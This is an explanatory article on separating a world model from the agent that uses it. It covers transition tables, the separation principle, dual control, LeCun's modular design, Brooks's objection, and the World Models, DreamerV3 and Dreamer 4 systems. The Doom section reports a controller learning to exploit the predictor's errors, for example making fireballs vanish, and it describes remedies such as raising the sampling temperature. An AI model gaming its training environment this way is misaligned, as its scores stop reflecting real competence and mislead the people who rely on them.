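# Separating a world model from the agent that uses it

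## What would it mean to separate a world model from the rest of an agent?

A world model predicts what will happen next, given the present situation and an action. In artificial intelligence, it is usually part of an agent, a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, and the agent uses the predictions to choose. Separating the two means making the world model a distinct component that engineers can examine, train or replace without changing the component that chooses actions.

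An early control system by Jürgen Schmidhuber, which the survey *World Models* (2026) takes as its starting point, had a controller and an additional module, the world model, trained to predict future inputs from earlier inputs and actions. The term is now used more broadly. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, finds researchers using it both for explicit models, which can be run on their own, and for implicit ones, which are predictive patterns inside a network that has no separate function for the dynamics. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, counts any learned representation that captures some of an environment's structure, state or dynamics. For the question of separation, it works better to define a world model narrowly, as a learned or written predictor of the next state or observation, given the present one and an action. If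 every useful internal pattern counted as a world model, it would be hard to say what anyone was trying to separate.

### A robot in a corridor

Take a corridor of five cells in a row, numbered 1 to 5, and a robot that can try to step left or right. A step succeeds with probability 0.8. Otherwise the wheels slip and the robot stays where it is, and a step against an end wall also leaves it in place. The cell the robot occupies is the *state*, written $s$, and "left" or "right" is the *action*, $a$. The *transition probability* $p(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance of ending up in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. All the transition probabilities fit in one small table:

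| Present cell | After "left" | After "right" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (1.0) | 2 (0.8), 1 (0.2) |
| 2 | 1 (0.8), 2 (0.2) | 3 (0.8), 2 (0.2) |
| 3 | 2 (0.8), 3 (0.2) | 4 (0.8), 3 (0.2) |
| 4 | 3 (0.8), 4 (0.2) | 5 (0.8), 4 (0.2) |
| 5 | 4 (0.8), 5 (0.2) | 5 (1.0) |

This table is a complete world model of the corridor, and no goal appears anywhere in it.

A *policy*, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. Suppose the robot has to deliver a parcel to cell 5, where the run ends. A sensible policy is $\pi(\text{right} \mid s) = 1$ in cells 1 to 4. *Reward* is the score for one step, say −1 for every attempted step until the parcel arrives. *Value* is the total reward expected from a state onwards. Moving one cell to the right takes 1/0.8 = 1.25 attempts on average, so under this policy cell 4 has a value of −1.25 and cell 1 has a value of −5.

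If the destination moves to cell 1, the policy flips to "left" everywhere, but the table stays the same. According to Oh, world models are attractive in practice because the agent can take on a new task, with a new goal or reward function, without relearning how the environment behaves. If the destination stays at cell 5 but the floor is polished until steps succeed only half the time, every 0.8 and 0.2 in the table becomes 0.5. The policy stays the same, since stepping left still gets the parcel no closer, but the value of cell 1 falls to −8. Value depends on the table, the policy and the reward together, so a network that has learned only values holds a blend of all three.

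The best policy can still depend on the transition table, even though the table never depends on the policy. Suppose the robot can also summon a porter, who delivers the parcel at once for a reward of −6. Walking from cell 1 yields −5 on the dry floor, so the robot should walk. On the polished floor walking yields −8, so it should summon the porter. Someone who separates the table from the policy therefore still has to work out a new policy when the world changes.

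Real robots also don't receive a cell number. They receive *observations*, such as camera images, which may not settle what the state is. Suppose the two end cells have a red wall and the three middle cells look identical. A robot leaves cell 1, its camera shows a plain wall, and it tries one more step right. The camera shows a plain wall again. The robot is in cell 3 with probability 0.8 and in cell 2 with probability 0.2, and no amount of staring at the latest image will improve on that. (Note that the calculation already used the transition table.)

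An *encoder* turns raw input into a *latent state*, a compact internal description of the situation. The *dynamics model* predicts how the latent state changes after an action, and a *decoder* turns a latent state back into output, such as a picture of the corridor. Running the dynamics model repeatedly on its own predictions gives a *rollout*, a sequence of imagined steps. Zhu warns against confusing the latent state with the environment's true state. The agent constructs the latent state from what it has observed, and the two need not correspond one to one. In the corridor, an encoder that receives only the current image has to give cells 2, 3 and 4 the same description, but one that also receives the history can record "probably 3, possibly 2".

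### The probability of a whole run

The split between table and policy has an exact mathematical form. A *trajectory* $\tau$ is a sequence of states and actions that actually occurs. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, gives the standard expression for its probability:

$$p(\tau) = p(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\; p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

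Here $p(s_1)$ is the probability of the starting state. After that, each time step contributes one policy term and one transition term.

Suppose the policy chooses right with probability 0.9 and left with probability 0.1. The robot starts in cell 3 and tries to go right three times. It moves to cell 4, slips and stays there, then reaches cell 5. The policy terms multiply to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, and the transition terms multiply to 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128, so the run has a probability of about 0.093. Under a policy that tosses a fair coin, the policy terms multiply to 0.125 and the run has a probability of 0.016. The ratio of the two probabilities is about 5.8, and it depends only on the policies, because the transition factor of 0.128 is the same in both and cancels.

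The formula describes the joint behaviour of the agent and its environment, so its terms need not correspond to parts of the agent. It follows from the rules of probability plus one assumption, that the next state depends only on the present state and action. It holds even for a robot whose entire control system is a piece of tape marked "go right". That robot contains no predictions, and its wheels and the floor determine the transition terms.

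The formula also doesn't settle the matter for a network that does make predictions, because the same joint behaviour factorises in more than one way. Zhu compares two factorisations. The first multiplies a policy by a forecast of what the chosen action will lead to. The second multiplies a forecast of the future, made without knowing the action, by an *inverse dynamics* term, which is the probability of each action given what happened before and after it. In cell 3, with the erratic policy, the first gives the probability that the robot chooses right and arrives in cell 4 as 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The second gives it as 0.72 × 1, because the robot arrives in cell 4 with probability 0.72 and can only get there by choosing right. Both calculations are correct. If the coin toss replaces the erratic policy, only the 0.9 changes in the first calculation, but in the second the forecast itself drops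 from 0.72 to 0.4, because it depends on how often the robot chooses right.

A network trained on records of states and actions could follow either route, or neither in a recognisable form. Zhu also points out that one network with shared parameters can produce both the action probabilities and the forecasts. The formula gives no reason to expect the network to hold the policy and the table in separate groups of parameters.

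In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) distinguish world models that designers build in from those that a network may develop by itself. In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns from reward with the help of an explicit model. The designers decide where that model sits and how it learns, so its location is known. In other networks, researchers have to show from the internals that a model is present, because accurate behaviour is not enough evidence. For example, a program could predict every next tic-tac-toe board perfectly from a lookup table of move sequences, but they think it unhelpful to credit such a program with a model of the game.

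Their own criterion requires, roughly, that a simple function can compute a meaningful description of the world from the network's internal activity, and that the same kind of function could not compute it directly from the input. They illustrate it with a robot vacuum cleaner whose control network converts camera images into something equivalent to a position on a floor plan as an intermediate step. The criterion covers only the representation of the present state. They leave the effects of actions, which are what the transition table contains, to future work.

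### Three senses of "separate"

Researchers who call a world model separate may mean any of three things. Each has its own test.

A world model is *separate in interface* if someone can query it alone, through defined inputs and outputs. One can test this by entering "cell 3, left" and checking whether the model returns a forecast without the policy influencing which action is considered. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a system on a car-racing game and published a demonstration in which the trained driver steers through a track generated by the world model. A visitor can override the driver's actions and watch the generated track respond. The test is harder to apply to world-action models, which *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (Lu, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) defines as models that generate future observations and actions together, because the action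 is an output rather than an input.

A world model is *separate in training* if nothing adjusts its parameters to improve reward or to imitate actions. One can check this by listing every loss, meaning every error measure that training tries to reduce, and tracing which parameters each one changes. Ha and Schmidhuber's racing system meets this definition. They collected 10,000 runs of random driving and used them to train first an encoder and decoder, then a predictor. The encoder and decoder, with about 4.3 million parameters, compressed each frame into 32 numbers. The predictor, with about 422,000 parameters, forecast the next compressed frame from the current one, the action and its own memory. Only the controller, with 867 parameters, had access to the reward. The system averaged 906 points over 100 trials, where 900 counts as solving the game.

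This test concerns which parameters change, not which modules a training signal passes through. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) contains an early example in which the model's weights stay fixed while gradient information, which training uses to compute its adjustments, travels back through the model and changes the controller. Holding one module's parameters constant while others train is called *freezing*. A frozen model remains separate in training however much the controller learns through it.

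A world model is *separate in content* if its predictions hold for any policy or goal, so that another agent can use it. The test is to freeze the model, attach an agent that behaves differently, and compare the model's forecasts with what happens. Ha and Schmidhuber came close to running this test. Their model had learned from random driving, and when they placed the trained driver inside the track it generated, the driver's policy appeared, in their words, to "somewhat function". This result is encouraging, but it is an impression of how the car drove and doesn't measure the accuracy of the forecasts.

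In the corridor, a world model can be separate from the agent in some of these senses but not others. Suppose an engineer fills in the transition table by counting outcomes in a log from a robot that always went right. The entries for "right" come out near 0.8. The log contains nothing about "left", so the engineer enters a default, "stays put". Anyone can query this table, and no reward or imitation loss altered it, so it passes the interface and training tests. It fails the content test when an agent has to reach cell 1, because according to the table no step to the left ever works. Zhu notes that predictors that take no action as input, such as models trained on plain video, have a related weakness because they average over the behaviour in their data.

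A goal can also affect the world model through the choice of data. Say the engineer keeps only the runs that got from cell 3 to cell 5 in two attempts. Every step in those runs succeeded, so the count gives a success probability of 1.0 instead of 0.8. The table's numbers now reflect lucky runs rather than how the floor behaves, even though no loss involving reward changed them. Levine describes a similar distortion in planning methods that assume success and infer the actions from it. When outcomes are random, the inferred values are too optimistic, and an agent that acts on them may take extreme risks for a chance at one high-reward outcome.

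Reward can do damage more directly. Suppose the engineer tunes the table's numbers by trial and error, keeping whatever gets parcels to cell 5 fastest, while the robot steps in the direction with the better predicted chance of progress. Any success probability above zero for "right" produces the same behaviour, so the number could end up at 0.3 instead of 0.8. The robot still delivers flawlessly and the table can still be queried, but the table fails the training test. It also fails on content once another agent uses it to decide whether to hire the porter. At 0.3, walking from cell 1 appears to cost more than 13, so the agent pays 6 for a porter when walking would have cost 5.

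If the engineer adds a loss for wrong predictions and collects runs in both directions, the entries can settle back at 0.8. The table then passes the content test, but it still fails the training test because the reward is still adjusting it. Separation in training therefore neither guarantees separation in content nor is strictly necessary for it. It stops the reward from adjusting the predictions directly, but the goal can still influence them through the data.

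Interface is a separate criterion. A single network might take a cell and a destination as input and output only the next action. It fails the interface test because there is nowhere to enter "cell 3, left". We therefore can't run the content test, and we don't know whether the network has internal machinery that could produce the correct answer.

### Splitting the agent and splitting the model

Separating a world model from the rest of the agent is different from dividing the world model itself into parts. Suppose the corridor also has a lamp that flickers on and off at random. The five cells and two lamp states make ten joint states, so with two actions a single table needs twenty rows. But because the lamp and the robot don't affect each other, a ten-row table for the robot and a two-row table for the lamp can replace it. The probability of any joint outcome is the product of the two separate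 probabilities. Writing a model as a combination of smaller ones is also called *factorisation*, but here it divides the transition term itself rather than separating the policy from the transitions.

Whether the world model can be cleanly split into separate tables depends on how the world works. If someone wires the lamp to a motion sensor in cell 3, the lamp's table needs the robot's position as an input, and the split is no longer clean. The rewiring doesn't change the boundary between the world model and the policy. An undivided table of twenty rows can pass all three tests, and two separate tables can fail the content test if both came from a robot that only ever went right.

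## Why make the world model a separate part?

The most direct way to build an agent is to leave out the world model. In *behaviour cloning*, as Zhu describes it, a network learns to reproduce the actions in recorded demonstrations but isn't trained to predict their effects. With a separate world model, engineers have to train a second component and maintain an interface, so they need a good reason to build one.

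### The engineering case

One reason to keep the world model separate is that it can be reused when the goal changes. Suppose a warehouse robot has a model that predicts where a trolley will roll when pushed, and its owner now wants the trolley at a different door. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes a simple planner, *random shooting*, that could handle the change. The planner draws many action sequences at random, runs each through the world model, scores the predicted outcomes with a cost function and picks the sequence with the lowest score. The robot carries out only the first action, takes a new measurement and plans again. Only the cost function depends on the goal, so the owner can change the door without retraining anything. A policy trained to imitate demonstrations would need demonstrations that cover the new door. According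 to Oh, standard reinforcement learning is also limited, because it entangles the dynamics of the environment with the rewards of a particular task.

Reuse requires a model that is separate in content, and a model can easily fall short of that. *AnyGoal* (2026) takes a world model trained on Push-T, a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into position, and applies it to Avoid-T, which requires only ordinary movement in the plane. The model performs poorly. It has met the individual states and actions before, but expert recordings contain few of the combinations that the new task needs. (Someone good at pushing a block presumably spends little time steering around it.)

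How well a world model's predictions carry over to new places also depends on how the environment is described to it. *Before We Adapt* (2026) trains two model-learning agents in one room of a four-room layout, then tests their one-step predictions in the other rooms without updating any parameters. The results depend strongly on which of three observation formats the agents receive. One possible reason is that a model that has tied what it learned to absolute coordinates can't apply it at coordinates it never visited, even where the same rules hold. But the rooms also differ in layout, so a model that receives only its position will inevitably make some errors where the walls have moved.

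Second, a world model can learn from recordings that a policy can't use directly. Behaviour cloning requires a record of the action someone took in each situation, and reinforcement learning requires rewards. Ordinary video usually has neither, but a world model can still learn from it by predicting the next frame. Engineers can start this training before they have chosen a task, or even a robot. Video alone doesn't show what the robot's own actions will do, so they also need recordings that include the actions, but they can hope to need far fewer of them. This benefit comes from separation in training, because prediction error can be used to adjust the model without reward or imitation.

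The third reason is that an agent can practise in a world model with fewer real trials. Yang (2026) argues in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* that learning agents have become superhuman mainly where trials take few resources, as in games. Trials are slower in other fields. A robot has to act in real time, a single action in machine-learning engineering can mean training a model for days, and in science it can take months to find out whether an idea worked. Yang proposes that agents in such fields should practise mostly inside a world model, with occasional real trials to correct both the model and the agent.

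Slow feedback also causes a statistical problem. By the time a reward arrives, the policy may have changed many times since it chose the action. Many algorithms correct for this by weighting each result by the new policy's probability of the action divided by the old policy's. Yang points out that this ratio can grow or shrink exponentially with the number of updates. If each update raised an action's probability by 10 percent, the ratio would reach about 117 after 50 updates, and a few old results would outweigh all the others. A fast world model returns an outcome while the policy that chose the action is still current. Yang also wants agents that operate computers to practise away from live accounts, where a mistake could move someone's money. Yang's paper is a position paper, and the benefit depends on the model being accurate, because an agent that practises in a faulty model learns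 actions that suit the model rather than the real world.

The last two benefits, testing predictions and tracing failures, require only separation in interface. Engineers can give the model situations and actions from a log and compare its forecasts with what happened next, without moving a robot. If a robot drops a glass and a single network maps images to motor commands, engineers know little more than that the command was bad. With a separate world model, they can enter the same situation and grip and check the forecast. If the model predicted that the glass would stay in the robot's grip, that suggests a fault in the model or in the encoder that supplied its representation of the glass. If the model predicted the fall and the planner chose the grip anyway, the fault lies in the planner or its cost function. Some safety researchers have further reasons for wanting a model with no agent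 attached, but the engineering case doesn't depend on those reasons.

### The separation principle

Control theory has an exact result about a closely related split, between an *estimator*, which works out the present state from noisy measurements, and a *controller*, which chooses the action. Under the *separation principle*, an engineer can design the two independently, connect them and still get the best possible performance, provided the system has linear dynamics, a quadratic cost, Gaussian noise and known parameters.

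Take a cart on a rail, at distance $s_t$ from where it should be. At each step a motor pushes it by $a_t$ and a random disturbance $w_t$ moves it a little further. A sensor reads its position with an error $v_t$:

$$s_{t+1} = s_t + a_t + w_t, \qquad o_t = s_t + v_t$$

Both kinds of noise have variance 1. The penalty at each step is $s_t^2 + r a_t^2$, where $r$ is the weight on effort, and at first $r = 1$.

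The best estimator here is a *Kalman filter*. It adds the push to its last estimate to predict the new position, then moves that prediction part of the way towards the sensor reading. The estimator gain $L$ is the fraction of the way. Let $M$ be the variance of the prediction's error once the filter has settled down. The best gain is $L = M/(M+1)$, and the correction shrinks the variance to $M/(M+1)$. The next disturbance adds 1 to that, so

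$$M = \frac{M}{M+1} + 1, \quad\text{which gives}\quad M^2 - M - 1 = 0$$

The positive solution is $M \approx 1.618$, and the estimator gain is about 0.618.

The controller pushes the cart back by a fraction $K$ of its estimated distance $\hat{s}_t$, so $a_t = -K\hat{s}_t$. Apart from a constant due to noise, the future cost of being at distance $s$ is $Ps^2$ for some number $P$. If the controller chooses the best push at every step, then $P^2 - P - r = 0$ and $K = P/(P+r)$. With $r = 1$, the equation for $P$ is the same as the earlier one, and the control gain $K$ is also about 0.618.

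If the effort penalty $r$ becomes ten times as large, $P$ rises to about 3.70 and the control gain falls to about 0.27. The estimator gain stays at 0.618 because $r$ does not appear in the filter's equation. If the variance of the sensor's error rises to 10 instead, the estimator gain falls to 0.27 and the control gain doesn't change.

The cart's true position changes by $a_t + w_t$ and the filter's prediction changes by $a_t$, so the motor's push $a_t$ cancels when we subtract one from the other. The new error is the old error plus $w_t$, so no controller can make the estimates better or worse. The average squared distance is therefore the average squared estimate plus a fixed 0.618 for the error in the estimate, and the controller only has to deal with the first term. It can treat the estimate as if it were the true position, which control theorists call *certainty equivalence*.

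A full proof has to show that no other controller, including a nonlinear one, does better. *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* (2011) finds that some early treatments overlooked that a nonlinear controller can make the signals non-Gaussian. It gives a rigorous proof that also covers a much broader class of noise.

Under the principle, the controller still depends on the world model. The estimator uses the cart's dynamics to predict the next position, and an engineer designing the controller uses the same dynamics to work out what a push will achieve. If every displacement grew by 20 percent per step, so that $1.2s_t$ replaced $s_t$ in the first equation, the control gain would rise to 0.79 and the estimator gain to 0.66. The estimator is separate in content because an engineer can change the goal without changing the estimator, but if the dynamics change, the engineer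 has to redesign both the estimator and the controller.

### When an action is also an experiment

Engineers rarely know the parameters exactly. A simple approach is to collect data, fit a model and design the controller as though the model were true. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) shows that this works well for linear systems with quadratic costs. The loss in performance relative to the best possible controller grows with the square of the model's error, so halving the error cuts the loss to about a quarter.

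That result takes the data as given. When an agent has to learn while it acts, its actions also determine what it learns. Around 1960 the Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum called this problem *dual control*, because each action both steers the system and tests it.

Suppose the cart is 10 units from its target and its position is now visible exactly, but there is a 50% chance that someone has crossed the motor's wires, which would make each push move the cart by the intended amount in the opposite direction. The average effect of a push is then zero. A controller that treats this average as the true effect will calculate that pushing is wasted effort, so it will never push and never find out how the motor is wired. The cart will stay 10 units away, with a penalty of around 100 per step.

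A push of 3 would send the cart to about 13 or about 7. The disturbance has a standard deviation of 1, so a single reading would almost certainly reveal the wiring. The push immediately adds 18 to the loss, 9 from the effort and 9 because the average squared distance rises from 100 to 109. It is still worthwhile because the controller can then use what it learned about the wiring to bring the cart to its target.

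This means that a policy using a learned world model sometimes needs more than the model's single best guess. The policy may also need to know where the model is uncertain, so that it can try actions that would reduce the uncertainty. In the corridor example, the robot always went right, so its log contained no evidence about going left, and training more carefully on that log wouldn't have helped.

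The split can also fail when all the parameters are known. Suppose the strength of the cart's sensor signal is proportional to the push, so that the reading is $a_t s_t + v_t$. If the estimated distance is zero, the standard controller doesn't push and the sensor returns pure noise. *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity* (2026) analyses such systems, in which the action affects the measurement. Because the action also influences the estimation error, the cancellation that justified separate design no longer occurs. A controller designed by the separation principle is sometimes still the best one, but in other cases it is a local *maximum* of the cost, so any small change would improve it.

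### LeCun's six modules

The most ambitious plan for a modular agent came from Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) divides the agent into six parts:

| Module | What it does |
|---|---|
| Configurator | Sets up the other modules for the task at hand |
| Perception | Estimates the present state of the world from the sensors |
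| World model | Fills in what perception missed and predicts possible futures |
| Cost | Computes one number for the agent's discomfort, using a fixed part for immediate discomfort and a trainable *critic* that predicts future discomfort |
| Actor | Proposes sequences of actions and looks for the one with the lowest predicted cost |
| Short-term memory | Keeps track of present and predicted states and their costs |

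The agent chooses an action much as it would with random shooting, except that the search needn't be random. Because every module is differentiable, the actor can calculate how a small change to each action would alter the predicted cost, and adjust the whole sequence to lower it. It then outputs the first action. LeCun expected the world model to learn mostly by passive observation, as a baby does in its first months, and less often by interaction.

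This design puts an interface between the modules, but the goal can still influence the world model. The configurator may adjust the model's parameters for each task, and the model needs to simulate only the part of the world relevant to that task. LeCun also wanted information about the cost to flow back through the other modules for learning as well as planning. If that learning changes the world model, the model is no longer trained separately, although fitting a model to the policy's needs has its own advantages.

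The 2022 outline left open how to train the critic, build the configurator and use the memory. Later work has concentrated on perception and the world model. For V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025, researchers trained an encoder and a predictor on more than a million hours of internet video. They then used less than 62 hours of robot recordings to train a predictor that takes actions as input. Robot arms could use this predictor to pick up and place objects by searching for actions whose predicted result resembled a picture of the goal. The cost function is only the distance between two latent states, and the system has no critic or configurator.

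### Brooks's objection

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, thought dividing an agent this way was a mistake. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he argued that "the world is its own best model". The world is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot should sense it often instead of relying on a stored description. He also doubted that a perception module could produce a description suitable for every purpose. An agent trying to reach some bananas needs to know where the boxes are and what is above what, but an agent deciding whether the bananas are rotten needs different information.

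Brooks instead divided his robots into behaviours, each of which ran from sensors to motors. His robots Tom and Jerry were toy cars whose entire control program fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates. One layer avoided collisions, another made the car wander and a third chased moving objects. Together they made the car follow things at a slight distance, although the chasing and avoiding layers had no information about each other. Brooks could test the first layer on a working robot before he added the next. He complained that in a conventional design, no module produces any behaviour until engineers have combined it with many others.

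His argument is strong against stored descriptions of the present but weaker against predictions, because no sensor can detect the result of an action the robot hasn't taken. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces this point to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism with a small-scale model of reality in its head could try out alternatives before acting. This matters for Yang's agents with access to bank accounts, which can't safely learn by trial and error the way a toy car can by bumping into things.

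The same article describes a language model that gave nearly perfect directions around Manhattan, but whose performance collapsed when researchers blocked 1 percent of the streets. With a consistent street map, it could easily have found detours. The example supports having a coherent model somewhere in the agent, which some theorists think any sufficiently capable agent must have anyway. It isn't evidence for or against building that model as a separate part.

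Brooks's worry about what passes between modules has a modern counterpart. In *Nonmodular architectures of cognitive systems based on active inference*, Baltieri and Buckley (2019) simulated a block on a frictionless surface, using an estimator and a controller designed by the separation principle. The controller reliably brought the block to rest at its target. When they added an outside force that was missing from the model, the estimates of position and velocity became inaccurate, and the block drifted away from the target.

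The cart shows how one mistake affects both the filter and the controller. Suppose a steady wind pushes the cart by 1 unit per step, and the model leaves out the wind. The filter's predictions always fall short, and its estimates settle 0.62 units below the true distance. The controller has to push back by 1 unit per step to hold the cart still. With a gain of 0.618, it does so only when the estimated distance is 1.62, so the cart sits 2.24 units from its target on average. Adjusting the two gains can shrink this offset but can't remove it while the system remains stable.

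Baltieri and Buckley instead merge estimation and control in one process, and their merged agent copes with the unknown force. They also show that in linear systems its mechanism amounts to *integral control*, in which the controller adds up past errors and pushes harder as the total grows. Engineers can also add integral control to a modular design, or include the force in the world model as another quantity to estimate. The experiment is therefore better evidence against relying on an incomplete model than against modularity. But it does show a limit to how well modules help locate faults, because the estimator and the controller both went wrong here when the error was in the model they shared.

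## How do working systems keep prediction and action apart?

A flaw in the model impaired the controller in Baltieri and Buckley's experiment, but nothing led the controller to exploit that flaw. The problem is worse when a controller learns by trial and error inside a learned model, because training favours whatever behaviour scores well there, even if it does so only because the model's forecasts are wrong.

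Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 system and Dreamer 4, which Google DeepMind published in September 2025, both freeze the world model while the policy learns inside it. The policy is a tiny separate component in the 2018 system, but in Dreamer 4 it shares most of its network with the world model.

### Ha and Schmidhuber's three parts

The racing system in *World Models* has an encoder, a predictor and a controller, which Ha and Schmidhuber trained in that order. The predictor is a *recurrent* network, which carries a memory, the hidden state $h$, from one step to the next. It returns a weighted mixture of five bell curves over the next frame's compressed code $z$ rather than one best guess, which helps in games where, say, a monster will either fire or hold fire. The controller computes its action as

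$$a_t = W\,[z_t\;\, h_t] + b$$

The controller takes the code's 32 numbers and the hidden state's 256 as inputs, and has three outputs, for steering, accelerating and braking. With a bias for each output, it has (32 + 256 + 1) × 3 = 867 parameters. An evolutionary algorithm tests 64 versions of the controller at a time, runs each one 16 times, and uses the average scores to generate the next 64.

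Ha and Schmidhuber also trained controllers that received only the code for the current image, to test whether the predictor helped. A linear controller averaged 632 points (± 251), wobbling along the track and missing sharp corners. Adding a hidden layer raised the average to 788 (± 141). The linear controller averaged 906 (± 21) when it also received the predictor's hidden state.

The predictor clearly helps, but the driver only reacts to its hidden state and doesn't plan by running rollouts. The hidden state draws on earlier frames, so it can show how fast the car is moving, which a single image can't. Some of the improvement may therefore come from memory rather than forecasting.

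### Playing the model instead of the game

The racing controller practised on real tracks, but in a second experiment Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller entirely inside the model. They used a level of the video game Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs that monsters throw across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the level.

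They again recorded 10,000 runs of random play. The predictor, now with about 1.7 million parameters, also predicted whether the player would die in the next frame, so that an imagined game could end. The controller had 1,088 parameters and didn't play the real game until after training.

In early experiments, the controller learned to exploit the predictor's errors. It moved so that the monsters sometimes never fired, and it could make a fireball vanish as it began to form, which no movement does in Doom. The predictor had learned from random play, so its forecasts were unreliable in situations that random play seldom reached. A controller that steered into those situations got a high score, so evolution kept it. The controller also received the predictor's hidden state, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's internal memory. *AI Finds A Way* (2026)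 retells the episode under the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game".

To remedy this, they made the model less predictable. The system generates each imagined frame by sampling from the predictor's mixture, and a setting called the *temperature*, $\tau$, controls how random the sampling is. The system raises the probability of each option to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the predictor gives a monster a 10% chance of firing. At $\tau = 1$ the chance stays at 10%. At $\tau = 0.5$ it falls to about 1.2%, and at $\tau = 0.1$ to less than one in a billion. At $\tau = 1.15$ it rises to about 13%.

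Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and then ran each one 100 times in the real game:

| Temperature during training | Steps survived in the model | Steps survived in Doom |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play, for comparison | – | 210 ± 108 |

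At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers survived almost to the end of the imagined game and then did no better in Doom than random play. At 0.10, the imagined monsters couldn't fire whatever the controller did, so it had nothing to learn and wasn't really cheating. At 1.00, the monsters did fire, but the controller still survived about a quarter less time in Doom than in the model.

Randomness helps because a trick that relies on one precise response from the predictor stops working when the response varies, while dodging fireballs still works. Too much randomness makes the imagined game too hard to learn from. The right amount has to be found by running the controllers in the real game. The best setting there, 1.15, comes fourth inside the model, where 0.10 scores highest.

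The Doom model is separate from the controller in both its interface and its training. Ha and Schmidhuber gave it the same inputs and outputs as the real game, so a controller can move from one to the other without changes. The score depends only on survival, so predicting death does bring the goal into the model, but the training loss penalises wrong predictions of death rather than death itself.

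The model's forecasts became unreliable when training pushed the controller towards the model's flaws. Freezing the model stopped the controller from changing the forecasts, but the controller still determined which forecasts the model made.

For harder games, Ha and Schmidhuber propose a cycle in which the trained controller plays the real game and the model is trained further on the new recordings. This should correct the model's forecasts in the parts of the game the controller visits. But the model would also learn to forecast the controller's actions, so that it could absorb skills such as walking, and it would then no longer be separate from the controller in training.

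### DreamerV3 learns while it plays

The Dreamer systems run this cycle continuously. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes the third version, DreamerV3, which learned more than 150 tasks with a single set of training settings. DreamerV3 has a world model, an *actor* (the policy) and a *critic* (which estimates value).

The world model, the actor and the critic all learn while the agent plays. The system stores its experience and trains the world model on replayed sequences. The actor and the model then generate short imagined sequences, from which the actor and the critic learn. In the real game, the actor chooses each action directly, without first simulating what would follow.

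The loss for the world model has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{model}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$$

The prediction loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$ penalizes errors in predicting the image, the reward and whether the episode continues. The dynamics loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}}$ moves the forecast of the next latent state towards the encoder's output, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$ changes the encoder so that its latent states are easier to forecast. Ha and Schmidhuber trained their encoder before their predictor, but here the two adapt to each other.

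The latent state has to contain whatever predicts the reward, so the goal influences what the model represents. But the reward term in the model's loss measures prediction accuracy, so a high reward doesn't lower the loss. In the published equations, the world model, the actor and the critic each have their own parameters and losses. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), which describes the previous version, states that the model stays fixed while the agent learns its behaviour, so the actor and critic can't change the model's representations.

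Learning during play also helps keep the actor from exploiting the model's errors. If DreamerV3's actor learned to extinguish imaginary fireballs, it would try this in the real game and get hit, and the recording would go into the model's training data. However, the agent needs real trials to find its mistakes, which is fine in a video game but less acceptable for a robot that could drop a glass.

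### Dreamer 4, phase by phase

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent trained to obtain a diamond in the video game Minecraft without any practice in the game itself. It learned from 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing. Obtaining a diamond takes an experienced human about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. DreamerV3 had already done it, but with simplified crafting commands and about 1,400 hours of play. Like the Doom controller, Dreamer 4 can't use its own mistakes to correct the model it depends on.

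In phase 1, the system learns to predict, without any tasks or rewards. A *tokeniser*, made up of the system's encoder and decoder, learns to compress video frames by reconstructing images with up to 90% of their patches hidden. It then stays frozen while the dynamics model learns to forecast the next frame's latent state from earlier frames and actions. The dynamics model is a *transformer*, a network that processes many vectors, or *tokens*, in parallel. It starts each forecast from random noise and cleans it up in four passes.

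Phase 2 introduces 20 tasks, such as mining a log or crafting an iron pickaxe. The designers add *agent tokens*, which specify the current task, to the tokens for images and actions. Small networks called *heads* take the transformer's output as their input. The policy head learns to imitate the recorded players and the reward head learns to predict success at the task, while the transformer continues to train on forecasting.

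Phase 3 is reinforcement learning in imagination. Each rollout starts from a recorded situation. The policy head chooses actions, the transformer predicts their results and the reward head scores them. A new value head estimates the reward still to come. Actions that lead to more reward than the value head predicted become more likely, and those that lead to less become less likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to a frozen copy of the policy learned by imitation. This should discourage the policy from exploiting the model's errors, because the recordings contain plenty of evidence about what happens when people play normally.

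Dreamer 4's losses show when its world model passes the test for separation in training:

| Phase | What the losses measure | What they change |
|---|---|---|
| 1, tokeniser | Errors in reconstructed images | Tokeniser |
| 1, dynamics | Errors in forecasts | Transformer |
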